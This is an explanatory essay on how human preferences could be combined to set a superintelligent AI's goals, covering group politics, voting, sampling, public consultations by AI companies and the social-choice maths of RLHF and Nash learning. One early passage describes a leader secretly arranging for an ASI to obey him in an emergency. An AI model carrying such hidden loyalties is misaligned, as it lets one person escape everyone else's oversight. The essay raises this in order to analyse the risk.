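Ruthenis thinks a small group might still do better than its members' motives suggest. He finds it more realistic for a group to compromise on making an ASI loyal to humanity than for every member to want this. In his example, a group includes both psychopaths and idealists, and each psychopath has to pretend to care about everyone because the idealists would otherwise unite against him. If the psychopaths all keep pretending for long enough, the concern they feign could end up in the ASI's goals.

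Pressure to conform could lead even selfish leaders to speak up for humanity. Suppose seven of twelve leaders are idealists, five are selfish, and a majority can expel anyone. A selfish leader who asks for a private share of power will lose his seat, so he has good reason to speak up for humanity like the rest. Even if the selfish leaders are a majority, they may all keep quiet if each believes he is almost alone.

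If all twelve must consent, however, a selfish leader no longer needs to pretend, since he can openly refuse to sign until the others give him what he wants. This is Buchanan and Tullock's holdout problem, and because of it, a veto that protects the members of an honest group could make a mixed group less faithful to outsiders. Majority rule avoids this problem, but the five selfish leaders can control the vote if they find each other and win over two idealists. If they do this in private, the other idealists may not notice until it is too late to stop them.

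Pretending also affects only what the others can see. A selfish leader might give moving speeches about humanity while secretly arranging for the ASI to obey him in an emergency, so the idealists would have to inspect the system as well as listen to him. And everyone must keep pretending until nobody can change the ASI's goals, because a leader who can still rewrite them after the ASI has made him safe from the others has no reason to keep pretending.

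Ruthenis says that the small group in his example would still hold ultimate power, and that its internal politics would decide the future. He doesn't offer the example as a way to avoid concentrating power. Even if the pretence succeeds completely, and twelve people agree, sincerely or not, that an ASI should serve humanity, their agreement doesn't tell them what the other eight billion people want. One idealist may think that serving humanity means ending all disease, while another thinks it means leaving every culture as it is, and the agreement gives them no faithful way to choose between the two.

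## What is lost when millions of people are consulted?

The obvious way for the twelve leaders to ask the other eight billion people what they want is to hold a vote, but a vote carries very little information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice between two candidates therefore carries at most one bit, and less if it is easy to predict. If we were already 95% sure how someone would vote, their ballot would add only about 0.29 bits on average. A ranking of ten options can take 3,628,800 forms, so it carries up to about 22 bits.

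A person's view of the future contains far more than that. A complete ranking of the billion or so ways to answer thirty yes-or-no questions would take about 30 billion bits, or nearly four gigabytes. Nobody has such a ranking in her head, and most people's preferences follow patterns that make them much shorter to describe. In the simplest pattern, which *Aggregation* calls separable, whether a person wants one thing doesn't depend on what else she gets. Thirty answers are then enough to identify her favourite combination.

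Those answers still leave out how much she cares about each question. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol hold a separate vote on each of three questions: whether an ASI may rebuild their cities, extend human lifespans, and create new kinds of minds. Each person would gain 1 from two of these projects and lose 3 from the third, and each objects to a different one. They all vote honestly, and every project passes by two votes to one, so everyone ends up at −1. All three would have preferred to reject every project, which would have left them at 0.

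People also gain little personally from studying the questions. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an American voter in 2008 had, on average, about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the presidential election. If the better candidate was worth \$10,000 to her, voting for that candidate was worth about a sixtieth of a cent. Economists call it rational ignorance when people don't learn about a subject because knowing more would do them so little good. A voter who cares about other people has more reason to learn. If the better candidate was worth \$100 to each of 300 million Americans, her vote was worth \$500 to the country. Concern for others might also give someone voting on an ASI's goals a good reason to study, but she could spend years on it and still not know what a proposed goal would lead to.

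Somebody also has to write the options, and whoever sets the agenda can sometimes choose the winner. The organisers could let anyone contribute, but campaign groups can then flood the process. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. It received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had produced 8.5 million of the fakes in favour of repeal, and one college student had submitted more than 7 million against it. Organisers can keep out fakes by checking identities or by choosing whom to invite, but both methods give them more control over who takes part.

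### Are US presidential elections unfaithful?

In his reply to the AI Futures Project, Ruthenis cites US presidential elections as an example of a broken process because they produced Biden and Trump as the top two choices. If AI developers used a similarly broken process to choose an ASI's goals, he expects the results would be "basically random" and possibly harmful.

He has a point about the options. In April 2024, before Biden withdrew, the Pew Research Center found that about half of registered voters would have replaced both Biden and Trump if they could. A ballot with only two names can't record that preference. The system also doesn't weigh everyone's vote equally. Biden won by about seven million votes in 2020, but Trump would have tied him in the Electoral College by making up fewer than 43,000 votes across three states. Many of Trump's supporters did not accept the result.

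The system does better on the other two conditions, at least when only two candidates are left. Voters then can't gain by voting for the candidate they like less, and a candidate whom everyone preferred would win. But both conditions are easy to meet after the parties have reduced millions of possible presidents to two.

Calling presidential elections "basically random" goes too far, because a random process would ignore the votes, and the candidate with more votes usually wins. Much of what Ruthenis dislikes comes from the way parties nominate candidates, which a different voting rule might improve. Presidential elections were also designed to fill an office for four years, not to find out what people want from the distant future. Ruthenis is right that they would be a terrible way to choose an ASI's goals, but that doesn't show that every process for a large population would be as bad.

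### Is a sample enough?

The organisers don't have to ask everyone. If a share $p$ of the population holds some view and they question $n$ people at random, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a random sample of 1,000 people from an evenly divided population, the margin of error is about three percentage points. The size of the population hardly matters, so 1,000 people drawn at random from the whole world would represent it about as accurately as 1,000 randomly chosen Belgians would represent Belgium. Drawing that global sample would be difficult because nobody has a list of all living people, but consulting 1,000 people is manageable.

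Small minorities are harder to measure. A group that makes up 1% of humanity has about 80 million members, and a random sample of 1,000 will include only about ten of them. The margin of error for their views is about 31 points, so the survey is almost useless for learning what they think. Organisers can question extra people from such groups, but they have to decide in advance which groups to look for.

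Even a perfect measurement wouldn't protect these 80 million people if the rule let everyone else outvote them. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in tests of AI models. An answer that most people accept may consistently fail one community, but averaging everyone's judgments into a single score makes the result look like a consensus. Sample size is therefore the smaller difficulty, because organisers can pay to survey more people, but money can't settle how much a minority's objection should count.

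### Rewarding agreement between camps

One answer is to look for proposals that opposing camps both support. Polis, a program for online consultations, asks participants to write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. Participants can't reply to each other, which removes much of the temptation to quarrel. The software groups people who vote alike and then looks for statements that every group supports. One of its scores multiplies together the share of each group that agrees with a statement.

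Suppose 70% of participants belong to one camp and 30% to the other. One statement has the support of 90% of the large camp and 10% of the small one, and another has the support of 60% of each. The first is more popular overall, by 66% to 60%. But its Polis score is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while the second scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

Civic-minded programmers in Taiwan worked with the government to set up vTaiwan, a process for consulting the public about digital policy. In 2015 they used Polis to ask how the country should regulate Uber. Fewer than 5,000 people took part. They were divided over Uber at first, but both sides supported statements on issues such as insurance and fair treatment of taxi drivers. Officials discussed these statements with Uber and the taxi industry in a public meeting, and in 2016 the government adopted rules that let licensed taxis find passengers through apps.

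vTaiwan let participants write the options themselves, so it recorded their views better than most consultations do. But the participants were volunteers, and nobody knows how well they represented a country of 23 million. The organisers supplied the topic, and the ministries could ignore the result.

Community Notes, on the social network X, puts the same idea to work without waiting for officials. Volunteers write notes that correct or explain misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. *Aggregation* describes a statistical model that separates a note's quality from its political appeal. In simplified form, the rating that person $i$ gives note $j$ is

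$$r_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + p_iq_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

$\mu$ is the average rating, $\alpha_i$ is how generous the rater is, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error. The rater's political position is $p_i$ and the note's slant is $q_j$, so their product is large when a note suits the rater's politics. The remaining term, $\beta_j$, is the note's quality, and X shows the note to everyone if $\beta_j$ is above a threshold.

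We can treat the two statements as notes and place the large camp at $p = 1$ and the small camp at $p = -1$. If we leave out the terms for the average and for generous raters, the first note has a quality of 0.5 and a slant of 0.4. Their sum is the large camp's 90%, and their difference is the small camp's 10%. The second note has a quality of 0.6 and no slant, so it ranks higher here too.

This protects a large minority well. In the example, the 30% have as much influence as the 70%, so each member of the smaller camp counts for more than twice as much as a member of the larger one. Someone who believes in one person, one vote may object. It protects a group of 1% much less, because if its members disagree with everyone else about something that doesn't follow the main political divide, the model may treat their ratings as random error.

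Losers have good reason to accept what Community Notes decides, since a note appears only if people on their own side also found it helpful. X publishes the code, so outsiders can check the calculation, though the company still sets the threshold and can change the rules. But requiring agreement across sides means that most notes never appear. A missing note does limited harm, but an ASI that acted only when opposing camps agreed would leave most disputed things as they are, which is the future the C group wanted.

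### Forty million decisions about cars

In 2016 researchers at MIT launched the Moral Machine, an online game that showed players a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked them to choose between two outcomes, such as killing an elderly pedestrian or a young one. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 that they had gathered almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. They estimated how much each feature, such as age, changed a character's chance of being spared, and found that players strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

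Another team, led by Ritesh Noothigattu, went further and built an aggregation rule from the data. They modeled the preferences of each of 1.3 million players from their answers, then combined the models so that a machine could settle dilemmas that nobody had voted on. An ASI would need something close to this, but the team's rule covers only a very narrow kind of decision.

The Moral Machine made players choose whom to save and didn't let them say that the car should ignore age, sex and social status. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) offered people the option of treating everyone equally, most took it. The Moral Machine therefore fails the first condition of faithfulness because of how the researchers wrote the question, and collecting another 40 million decisions wouldn't have fixed that. The players were also volunteers, and young, educated men were heavily overrepresented. Nobody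 had promised to act on the answers. A German government commission had already said in 2017 that cars must not choose victims by age.

### When AI companies ask

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, complains on its *Alignment Assemblies* page that, by default, important decisions about AI fall to a small share of the people they are likely to affect. In 2023 it and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, tried to involve more people by asking about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

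The participants used Polis to write more than 1,100 statements and vote on them. The organisers removed duplicates and statements they considered irrelevant or unusable. From the rest, they kept the statements with enough support in both opinion groups that Polis found, and reworded them as principles for training. About half of the resulting ideas matched Anthropic's existing list. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The first model did as well as the second on ordinary tasks and showed less bias on nine social dimensions.

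Lower bias is welcome, but it doesn't show that the model did what the participants wanted. The record of their wishes was fairly good until the organisers reworded it. The trained model was a research experiment, but when Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities.

OpenAI ran a similar exercise on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. OpenAI chose the prompts, produced four possible answers to each, and asked every participant to rank the answers to between five and twenty prompts, rather than comment on the Spec itself. A ranking of four answers carries at most 4.6 bits, so each person's rankings carried at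 most 92 bits, though participants also explained their choices in their own words.

A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec and agreed with people about 80% of the time. OpenAI presents this as broad support for its rules, but admits that the model had earlier learned from human preferences, which probably affected how it read the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec.

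Where people disagreed with the Spec, OpenAI tried to find out why in two ways. In one, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. In the other, an AI model proposed changes and tested which of them brought the rankings closer together. The researcher noticed things the model missed, such as the fact that people would want an AI to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but no researcher could read the answers of millions. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided what to adopt, and nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

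According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI changed its guidelines on political content but rejected two popular proposals, one to allow political messages tailored to particular audiences and the other to allow erotica for adults. OpenAI had good reason to be careful about the first, because someone who judges a single political message can't see what would happen if a company produced millions of them, each aimed at a different voter. But this raises the problem of informed preferences again. OpenAI decided which of the public's wishes rested on too little information, and it was also the party that would have had to change its product.

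### Bigger surveys

Later exercises have consulted many more than a thousand people. The Collective Intelligence Project reports in *Democracy and AI*, its review of 2025, that it ran six Global Dialogues with more than 10,000 participants across more than 70 countries. It chose participants to reflect different parts of the population, used AI to translate and guide the discussions, and looked for both views shared across groups and minority concerns.

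The project's results may be, as it claims, the world's most representative evidence of what people want from AI, but the other evidence is weak. If every dialogue had covered all 70 countries equally, each country would have had about 24 participants per dialogue, with a margin of error of 20 points. Reading one answer in isolation could also easily give the false impression that people wanted AI to govern them. Overall, 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives, but only 28% agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

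The organisation says that Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used its findings to test their assumptions and plan evaluations, but it doesn't name a decision that any of them reversed. In a comment on the review, a reader, Brian Charlebois, objects that the organisers tightly control the topics, participants and sessions. He would prefer a permanent public database where anyone could post any opinion without moderation. That is roughly the system the Federal Communications Commission had in 2017, but his version would have even less protection against fake submissions like the college student's.

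The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for the first Anthropic Public Record, published in June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The national margin of error is 0.6 percentage points. A group that makes up 1% of the population would have about 520 members in a sample this size, enough to measure their views to within four or five points, so the survey largely overcomes the problem of hearing from too few people in small minorities within one country. Opinion in some places is still hard to measure, and the margin for Wyoming is 9.1 points.

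Asking many people did not make the answer options more informative. Anthropic gave people a list of 17 hopes for AI and asked for their top three, which allows 680 combinations, or about nine bits of information per person. The most common choice was curing diseases, which 48% of people picked. Anthropic can learn from this what kind of benefit people like to imagine, but not what they would give up for it. The answers would not settle whether an ASI should cure cancer sooner or take a safer path that takes ten years longer.

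In December 2025, Anthropic had also invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview with an AI. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people accepted, from 159 countries and speaking 70 languages. They could answer in their own words, which recorded much more about each person than a list of options could. But for the main results, Claude put each person's hopes into one of nine categories, such as "time freedom" or "financial independence", which carries only about three bits of information. The full conversations still exist, so a better method could recover more.

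The interviews also included only people who already used Claude. In Anthropic's other survey, 70% of Americans who never used AI worried that it would take away jobs, compared with 54% of those who used it at work every day. Interviews with users alone will therefore tend to understate the public's worry about AI, no matter how many people take part.

### How much did the organisers keep?

Anthropic says the interviews "help shape how we build Claude", but it hasn't committed to doing anything specific with the answers. OpenAI hadn't either, so its reviewers could have refused a change that all 1,000 of its participants wanted. Only Community Notes comes close to guaranteeing that a unanimous preference is respected, because a note appears automatically if people of every political position rate it as helpful.

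The exercises have also faced little manipulation by participants. Few people will bother to lie in a survey that a company may ignore, and the organisers of the smaller exercises chose whom to invite. If the same survey decided the goals of an ASI, governments and companies would spend fortunes trying to manipulate it, and nobody has tested these methods against such efforts. Community Notes has faced more manipulation than the surveys have, but only individual posts are at stake there.

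We also don't know whether people on the losing side would accept the results, since in most cases nobody has imposed anything on them. OpenAI says one weakness of its own exercise is that people may find it hard to trust a process when they can't follow its automated steps. The Public Record suggests that a company running the process would start at a disadvantage. Only 15% of the Americans surveyed trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts.

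The organisers also did not let the public decide the largest questions. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists the points in an AI system's development at which the public could have a say. The first is the decision whether to build the system at all. Later ones include which data to collect, how to label them and what to train the system to achieve. Collective Constitutional AI let the public influence part of the training for one experimental model, and OpenAI consulted people about the behaviour of models it had already decided to build. In the Public Record, 27% of Americans put slowing down AI development for safety among the three things they most wanted from the industry, but the survey gave them no power to make that happen.

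Bachmann and colleagues add that some people's preferences may deserve more weight than others' at particular stages, for example because a decision affects them more. They want the public to set these weights democratically too, perhaps through a council of citizens advised by experts. Somebody would first have to choose the council and the experts, much as the town with 60 teenagers had to choose an electorate before its vote.

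## How do today's AI training methods combine people's preferences?

Raters are people, usually paid, who compare a model's answers during its training. They have had far more influence on AI models than public consultations have. Companies use raters' judgments mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Suppose a user asks whether she should leave her job to look after her father. The developers have a model write two answers, and a rater picks the better one. They repeat this with many questions, pairs of answers and raters. They then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts these choices. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer $y$ to answer $z$ is

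$$P(y \succ z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%.

Finally, the developers train the original model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its old behaviour. Researchers call the resulting pattern of answers a policy. In the ideal case, the trained model gives answer $y$ with probability

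$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the original model would have given that answer, and a larger $\lambda$ pushes training harder towards high scores.

The Bradley–Terry formula suits cases where each answer has one true quality and raters sometimes misjudge it. If 60% of raters think the user should keep her job and 40% think she should leave, the formula treats their disagreement as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that when people really want different things, fitting the scores amounts to combining their preferences, even if the developers never thought about a voting rule.

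### RLHF as a voting rule

An answer's Borda score is the average share of raters who prefer it to a randomly chosen rival. RLHF ranks answers by their Borda scores if it has unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Suppose the reward model predicts that an answer will win 50% of its comparisons, but it wins 60%. Raising the answer's score would improve the fit, so at the best fit, every answer's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate, which is its Borda score. A higher reward score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the equation for this best fit in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments.

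Suppose five raters compare two answers, A and B, to a user's question. Three prefer A, so A gets the higher score. The developers then add C, a slightly worse paraphrase of B. The three raters who preferred A now rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
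| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B now wins, although no rater has changed their mind about A and B. If we set C's score at 0, the best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. The reward model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but 60% prefer A. Training can then magnify the error. If the original model was equally likely to give A or B, the trained model gives B about 1.4 times as often as A when $\lambda$ is 1, and about 21 times as often when $\lambda$ is 10.

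Arrow's theorem gives us some reason to tolerate a rule that lets a third answer, C, affect the order of A and B. But under such a rule, whoever picks the answers for comparison can help B by adding bad copies of it. This can also happen by accident, because language models tend to produce many versions of one answer.

Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. It works for copies that raters can barely tell apart. But in our example every rater can see that C is worse than B, so even if B and C each counted half as much as A, the reward model would still predict that 53% of raters prefer B to A. The developers would also have to decide how similar two answers must be to count as copies.

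Another option is to have several raters judge each pair and record only the majority's choice. A then beats both B and C and stays in first place. This is Copeland's method, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems process their data this way to remove noise. The drawback is that a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous vote.

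Borda's choice, B, is also defensible, because two of the five raters put A last and none puts B last. Borda scores favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, though critics say this rewards blandness.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

Borda scores always respect a unanimous preference. In the example, everyone prefers B to C, so B scores higher. But RLHF has this guarantee only if the reward model can set each answer's score independently. Real reward models must also score answers that nobody has rated, so they calculate scores from an answer's features, and correcting one score will change others.

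*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a small example of how fitting a reward model can go wrong, presented here with invented labels. A single rater judges three answers by their warmth and accuracy, and cares ten times as much about accuracy. Answer A is much warmer than B and equally accurate. Answer C is very slightly more accurate than B and very slightly less warm. She therefore ranks them A, C, B. The reward model has one weight for warmth and one for accuracy, and their overall size is limited. Two of the three comparisons involve a large difference in warmth, so the best fit puts nearly all the weight on warmth. B then scores higher than C, although the only rater prefers C.

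When raters disagree about which answer is better, a large gap between the two scores fits their choices badly, so disagreement can limit the weights without an explicit cap. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proved that a reward model which adds up weighted features can reverse a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy later proved that more flexible models, including small neural networks, can do so too. They also show that the additive kind respects unanimity under idealised conditions, where the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and all the differences are equally large. Developers might therefore reduce the problem by choosing their comparisons more carefully.

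Such reversals may be rare, because large groups of raters seldom agree completely. But respecting unanimous preferences is the weakest requirement for combining preferences faithfully, and every standard voting rule meets it.

### What one choice leaves out

Comparisons also don't show how much people care. Suppose 19% of people get 1 unit of benefit from answer A and nothing from any other answer. The other 81% get nothing from A and 0.1 units from each other answer. The first group cares a lot, so it picks A 99% of the time. The second group cares much less, so it picks the other answer only 61% of the time. Every answer, including A, then wins about half of its comparisons, even though A's average benefit is about 0.19 and the others' is about 0.08.

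Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use a population like this to prove that if each rater makes only one comparison, no method can reliably find the best answer, however many raters take part. They measure a method by its distortion. This is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the case where the ratio is worst. When there are many possible answers, the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee is

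$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

As before, $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose what they prefer, and utilities here run from 0 to 1. If someone picks her least favorite answer over her favorite 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and the formula gives 2.34.

RLHF does worse. At the same $\beta$, its distortion is above 2.34 and at most about 5.5 if training can move the model any distance from the original. A penalty for moving away can make the distortion much larger. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve answer C, which most people love. Most people also find A slightly useful and B useless, but a tiny minority loves B. Because raters see A and B almost only beside C, the minority's strong preference for B can raise its score above A's. This wouldn't matter if the trained model could answer C. But if the original model almost never gave C, the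 penalty effectively limits the trained model to A and B, and training favors B, which is useless to nearly everyone. Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion in such cases can grow exponentially with $\beta$, and that it has no limit if developers can pair the answers in certain unbalanced ways.

Developers can recover some of the missing information with little extra data. If raters split evenly between two answers, they may all be indifferent and choosing at random, or they may form two opposed camps. One choice from each person looks the same in both cases. But if each rater also judges a second pair that differs in the same way, indifferent raters will give matching answers about half the time, and committed raters almost always will. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out how common each kind of preference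 is. Developers could then maximise the sum or product of people's utilities, or something else. They would need to record which choices came from the same person, which a pooled set of comparisons leaves out. Response times can also give clues about how strongly people feel.

### Lotteries and Nash learning

A reward model has to put answers in a single order, even when the majority's preferences form a cycle. Suppose the A group has 34 members and the B and C groups have 33 each. A majority still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The Borda scores are now 0.505 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.495 for C, so RLHF with no penalty would always choose A. If one person moved from the A group to the B group, it would always choose B.

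A maximal lottery avoids this jump. It assigns each option a probability so that, if we draw one option from it and one from any other lottery, a random person is at least as likely to prefer the first option as the second. With groups of 34, 33 and 33, it gives A and C a 34% chance each and B a 32% chance. Moving one person to another group changes these figures by no more than two percentage points.

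*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a training method. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how likely a random person is to prefer the first. It treats training as a game between two policies, each trained to produce answers that people prefer to the other's. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its policy. In one version, the model trains against a mixture of its current and original policies, so developers don't have to store the versions in between.

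For a single question, with no penalty for moving away from the original model, Nash learning's equilibrium is a maximal lottery. In the paraphrase example, the lottery always picks A, because majorities prefer A to both B and C. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't affect the outcome, but adding near-copies can. Because the preference model takes both answers as input, its predictions also depend less on which pairs the developers collected. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, 2.34 in the example, and keeps that guarantee when the trained model has to stay close to the original.

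Munos and colleagues think Nash learning fits the diversity of people's preferences better. That is true when majority preferences form a cycle (most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A). But when one answer beats every rival by majority vote, Nash learning gives that answer every time. If the same 51% of people win on every question, the other 49% never get the answer they prefer.

### Theorems and evidence

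The results on Borda scores, unanimity and distortion are theorems about idealised training. The Borda theorem assumes a reward model that can score every answer separately, while the unanimity theorems assume one that can't. A deployed system may not fit either description exactly. The distortion figures are worst cases over all possible populations, so the usual loss could be far smaller. None of these researchers measured how often a deployed chatbot goes against a majority of its users, or how much better another method would serve them. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' votes, uses the same Bradley–Terry calculation. Gölz and colleagues warn that its top model might therefore be less useful on average than a lower-ranked one, but they didn't test whether this has happened.

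In one experiment, Munos and colleagues used Nash learning to train models to summarise text and compared them with models trained by RLHF. However, another language model judged the summaries, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people who disagree with each other would be more satisfied with the models trained by Nash learning. Halpern and colleagues cite research on "preference collapse", in which training towards a reward concentrates a model's answers on a few favourites and amplifies majority views. A large $\lambda$ has the same effect in the paraphrase example.

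### Making the vote explicit

Several recent proposals keep people's preferences separate, then combine them with a rule that outsiders can inspect. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe training a set of reward models whose rankings differ as often as the raters' do. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, about 60% of the reward models should score A higher. A chatbot could then show several answers or vary them between conversations. The set of reward models records disagreement more faithfully than a single score, but it doesn't settle what to do when the same decision applies to everyone.

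In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) proposes choosing every answer by vote. Her system first learns a small number of scoring functions that capture the main ways people differ. It then represents each person by the weight they give each function, which it can estimate from only a few comparisons. When a question comes in, a language model writes several answers, a jury of these personal models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant runoff, because near-copies of an answer can't change its result. In our example, it would eliminate C and elect A.

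She tested the system with invented jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, setting by hand how much each group cared about six values, such as equality, authority and purity. For three questions, on gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, she drew 200 random juries of 30 and compared four voting rules. The personal models ranked 86–91% of pairs of answers the same way as the jurors' assigned values. The four rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but on only one of the three questions when the juries mixed all three centuries. On the other two, gender equality and marriage, instant runoff and simple plurality most often chose the 16th-century juries' favourite, while Borda and Copeland most often chose the 20th-century juries' favourite.

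No real people took part in the experiment, so it can't show that the system would represent anyone well. It illustrates how much the choice of voting rule can matter when jurors disagree. The language model that writes the candidate answers also limits the outcome, because the jury can choose only from those answers.

Freedman wants the jury to keep up with changing values, so developers would regularly question new people and add models of them. She proves that if a population's values shift by at most $\delta$ a year, and the jury includes everyone recruited in the last $\omega$ years, out-of-date jurors add at most

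$$\frac{(\omega - 1)\,\delta}{2}$$

to the distance between the jury's values and the population's. With a five-year window, this is $2\delta$. A shorter window would reduce the figure but leave fewer jurors, who might represent the population less well. The proof measures values only along the dimensions that the system learned at the start. If people came to care about something those dimensions don't capture, such as the treatment of digital minds, the jury could miss it entirely.

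In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) focus on what a rule for combining preferences should aim for. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as accuracy and warmth. A model's effect on each person then depends only on how much of each feature its answers contain on average, compared with answers chosen at random. Designers can look for the model with the largest total benefit while limiting how much any person or group may lose, but they still have to decide how to weigh different people's benefits and losses against each other.

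Wojtowicz and colleagues also strengthen the case for a lottery over people, whose main weakness is that only one person's wishes count. They show that when an AI makes many decisions, a single model can deliver the same average mix of features as the lottery. Everyone's preferences then affect what the model does, and under the paper's assumptions nobody can expect to gain by lying. Because this depends on averaging over many decisions, it wouldn't help much if an ASI had to make one enormous choice.

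### Who are the raters?

All these methods start with the people the developers choose to ask. For InstructGPT, a 2022 model that came before ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers. It selected them partly because their judgments on test questions matched those of its own researchers. Even so, they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. A better voting rule could have combined their views more accurately, but the result would still have reflected only the views of these contractors.

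Companies then apply the results far more widely. According to Halpern and colleagues, a preference model has to extend what it learns to new answers, questions and people. If developers pool the comparisons and count each one equally, a rater who makes 10,000 comparisons has a hundred times the influence of one who makes 100. Raters may also be following the company's instructions about what makes a good answer, in which case their choices partly record the company's preferences.

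### What a written constitution changes

In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model does some of the raters' work, comparing answers according to written principles. Written principles have a clear advantage for faithfulness because people can read them and object to them, which they can't easily do with millions of comparisons. People can also help write the principles, as about 1,000 Americans did for Collective Constitutional AI.

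But training still has to combine the principles. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter. If one answer is both more helpful and less toxic than another, it is better under both a helpfulness principle and a toxicity principle. The theorems about unanimity show that training can still give it the lower score. A few principles will all favor the same answer much more often than thousands of raters will, so the problem could come up more often with principles. Hollender and Kraiczy didn't test any company's constitution, so we don't know whether it does.

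Principles can also conflict. If the user asks how long her father is likely to live, an honest answer may not be the kindest one. Halpern and colleagues note that someone still has to use discretion in such cases. The constitution's writers can rank the principles, but they can't foresee every case, and the model has to weigh the principles itself in those they miss. It may do so partly according to what it learned from earlier raters, whose influence the constitution was supposed to replace.

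Constitutions are attractive for an ASI because a general principle is easier to apply to an unforeseen question than a list of past choices. But people can also more easily support a general principle for conflicting reasons, as with Mongin's bridge. Two people might both vote for "respect human dignity", one because she expects it to permit assisted dying and the other because he expects it to forbid the practice. An AI that had to decide such a case could not use their votes to choose between the two readings.

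## Can language models interview and represent everyone?

An interviewer could have asked those two voters what they meant by "dignity". Until recently, organisers couldn't afford to ask more than a few thousand people such questions, but a language model can now conduct the interviews. If each interview took 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), interviewing eight billion people would take 80 trillion tokens. At an illustrative price of \$1 per million tokens, that would cost \$80 million, or one cent per person.

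Ten thousand tokens are enough for a long conversation. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans by voice for about two hours each, and the transcripts averaged 6,491 words, or fewer than 10,000 tokens. One cent per person is still too low, because a model processes the whole conversation again each time it replies. With 100 exchanges of 100 tokens each, it would process about 505,000 tokens per person, and the total for everyone on Earth would rise to about \$4 billion. Paying people for their time would cost far more. Park and colleagues paid each participant \$60 for the interview and a first round of surveys and experiments. Paying everyone on Earth the same would cost \$480 billion, which is less than governments have spent on some less important things.

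So neither time nor money rules out a conversation with everyone, but access is a harder problem because roughly a quarter of humanity doesn't use the internet. Park and colleagues interviewed people only in English, and their study doesn't show whether the method works as well in other languages.

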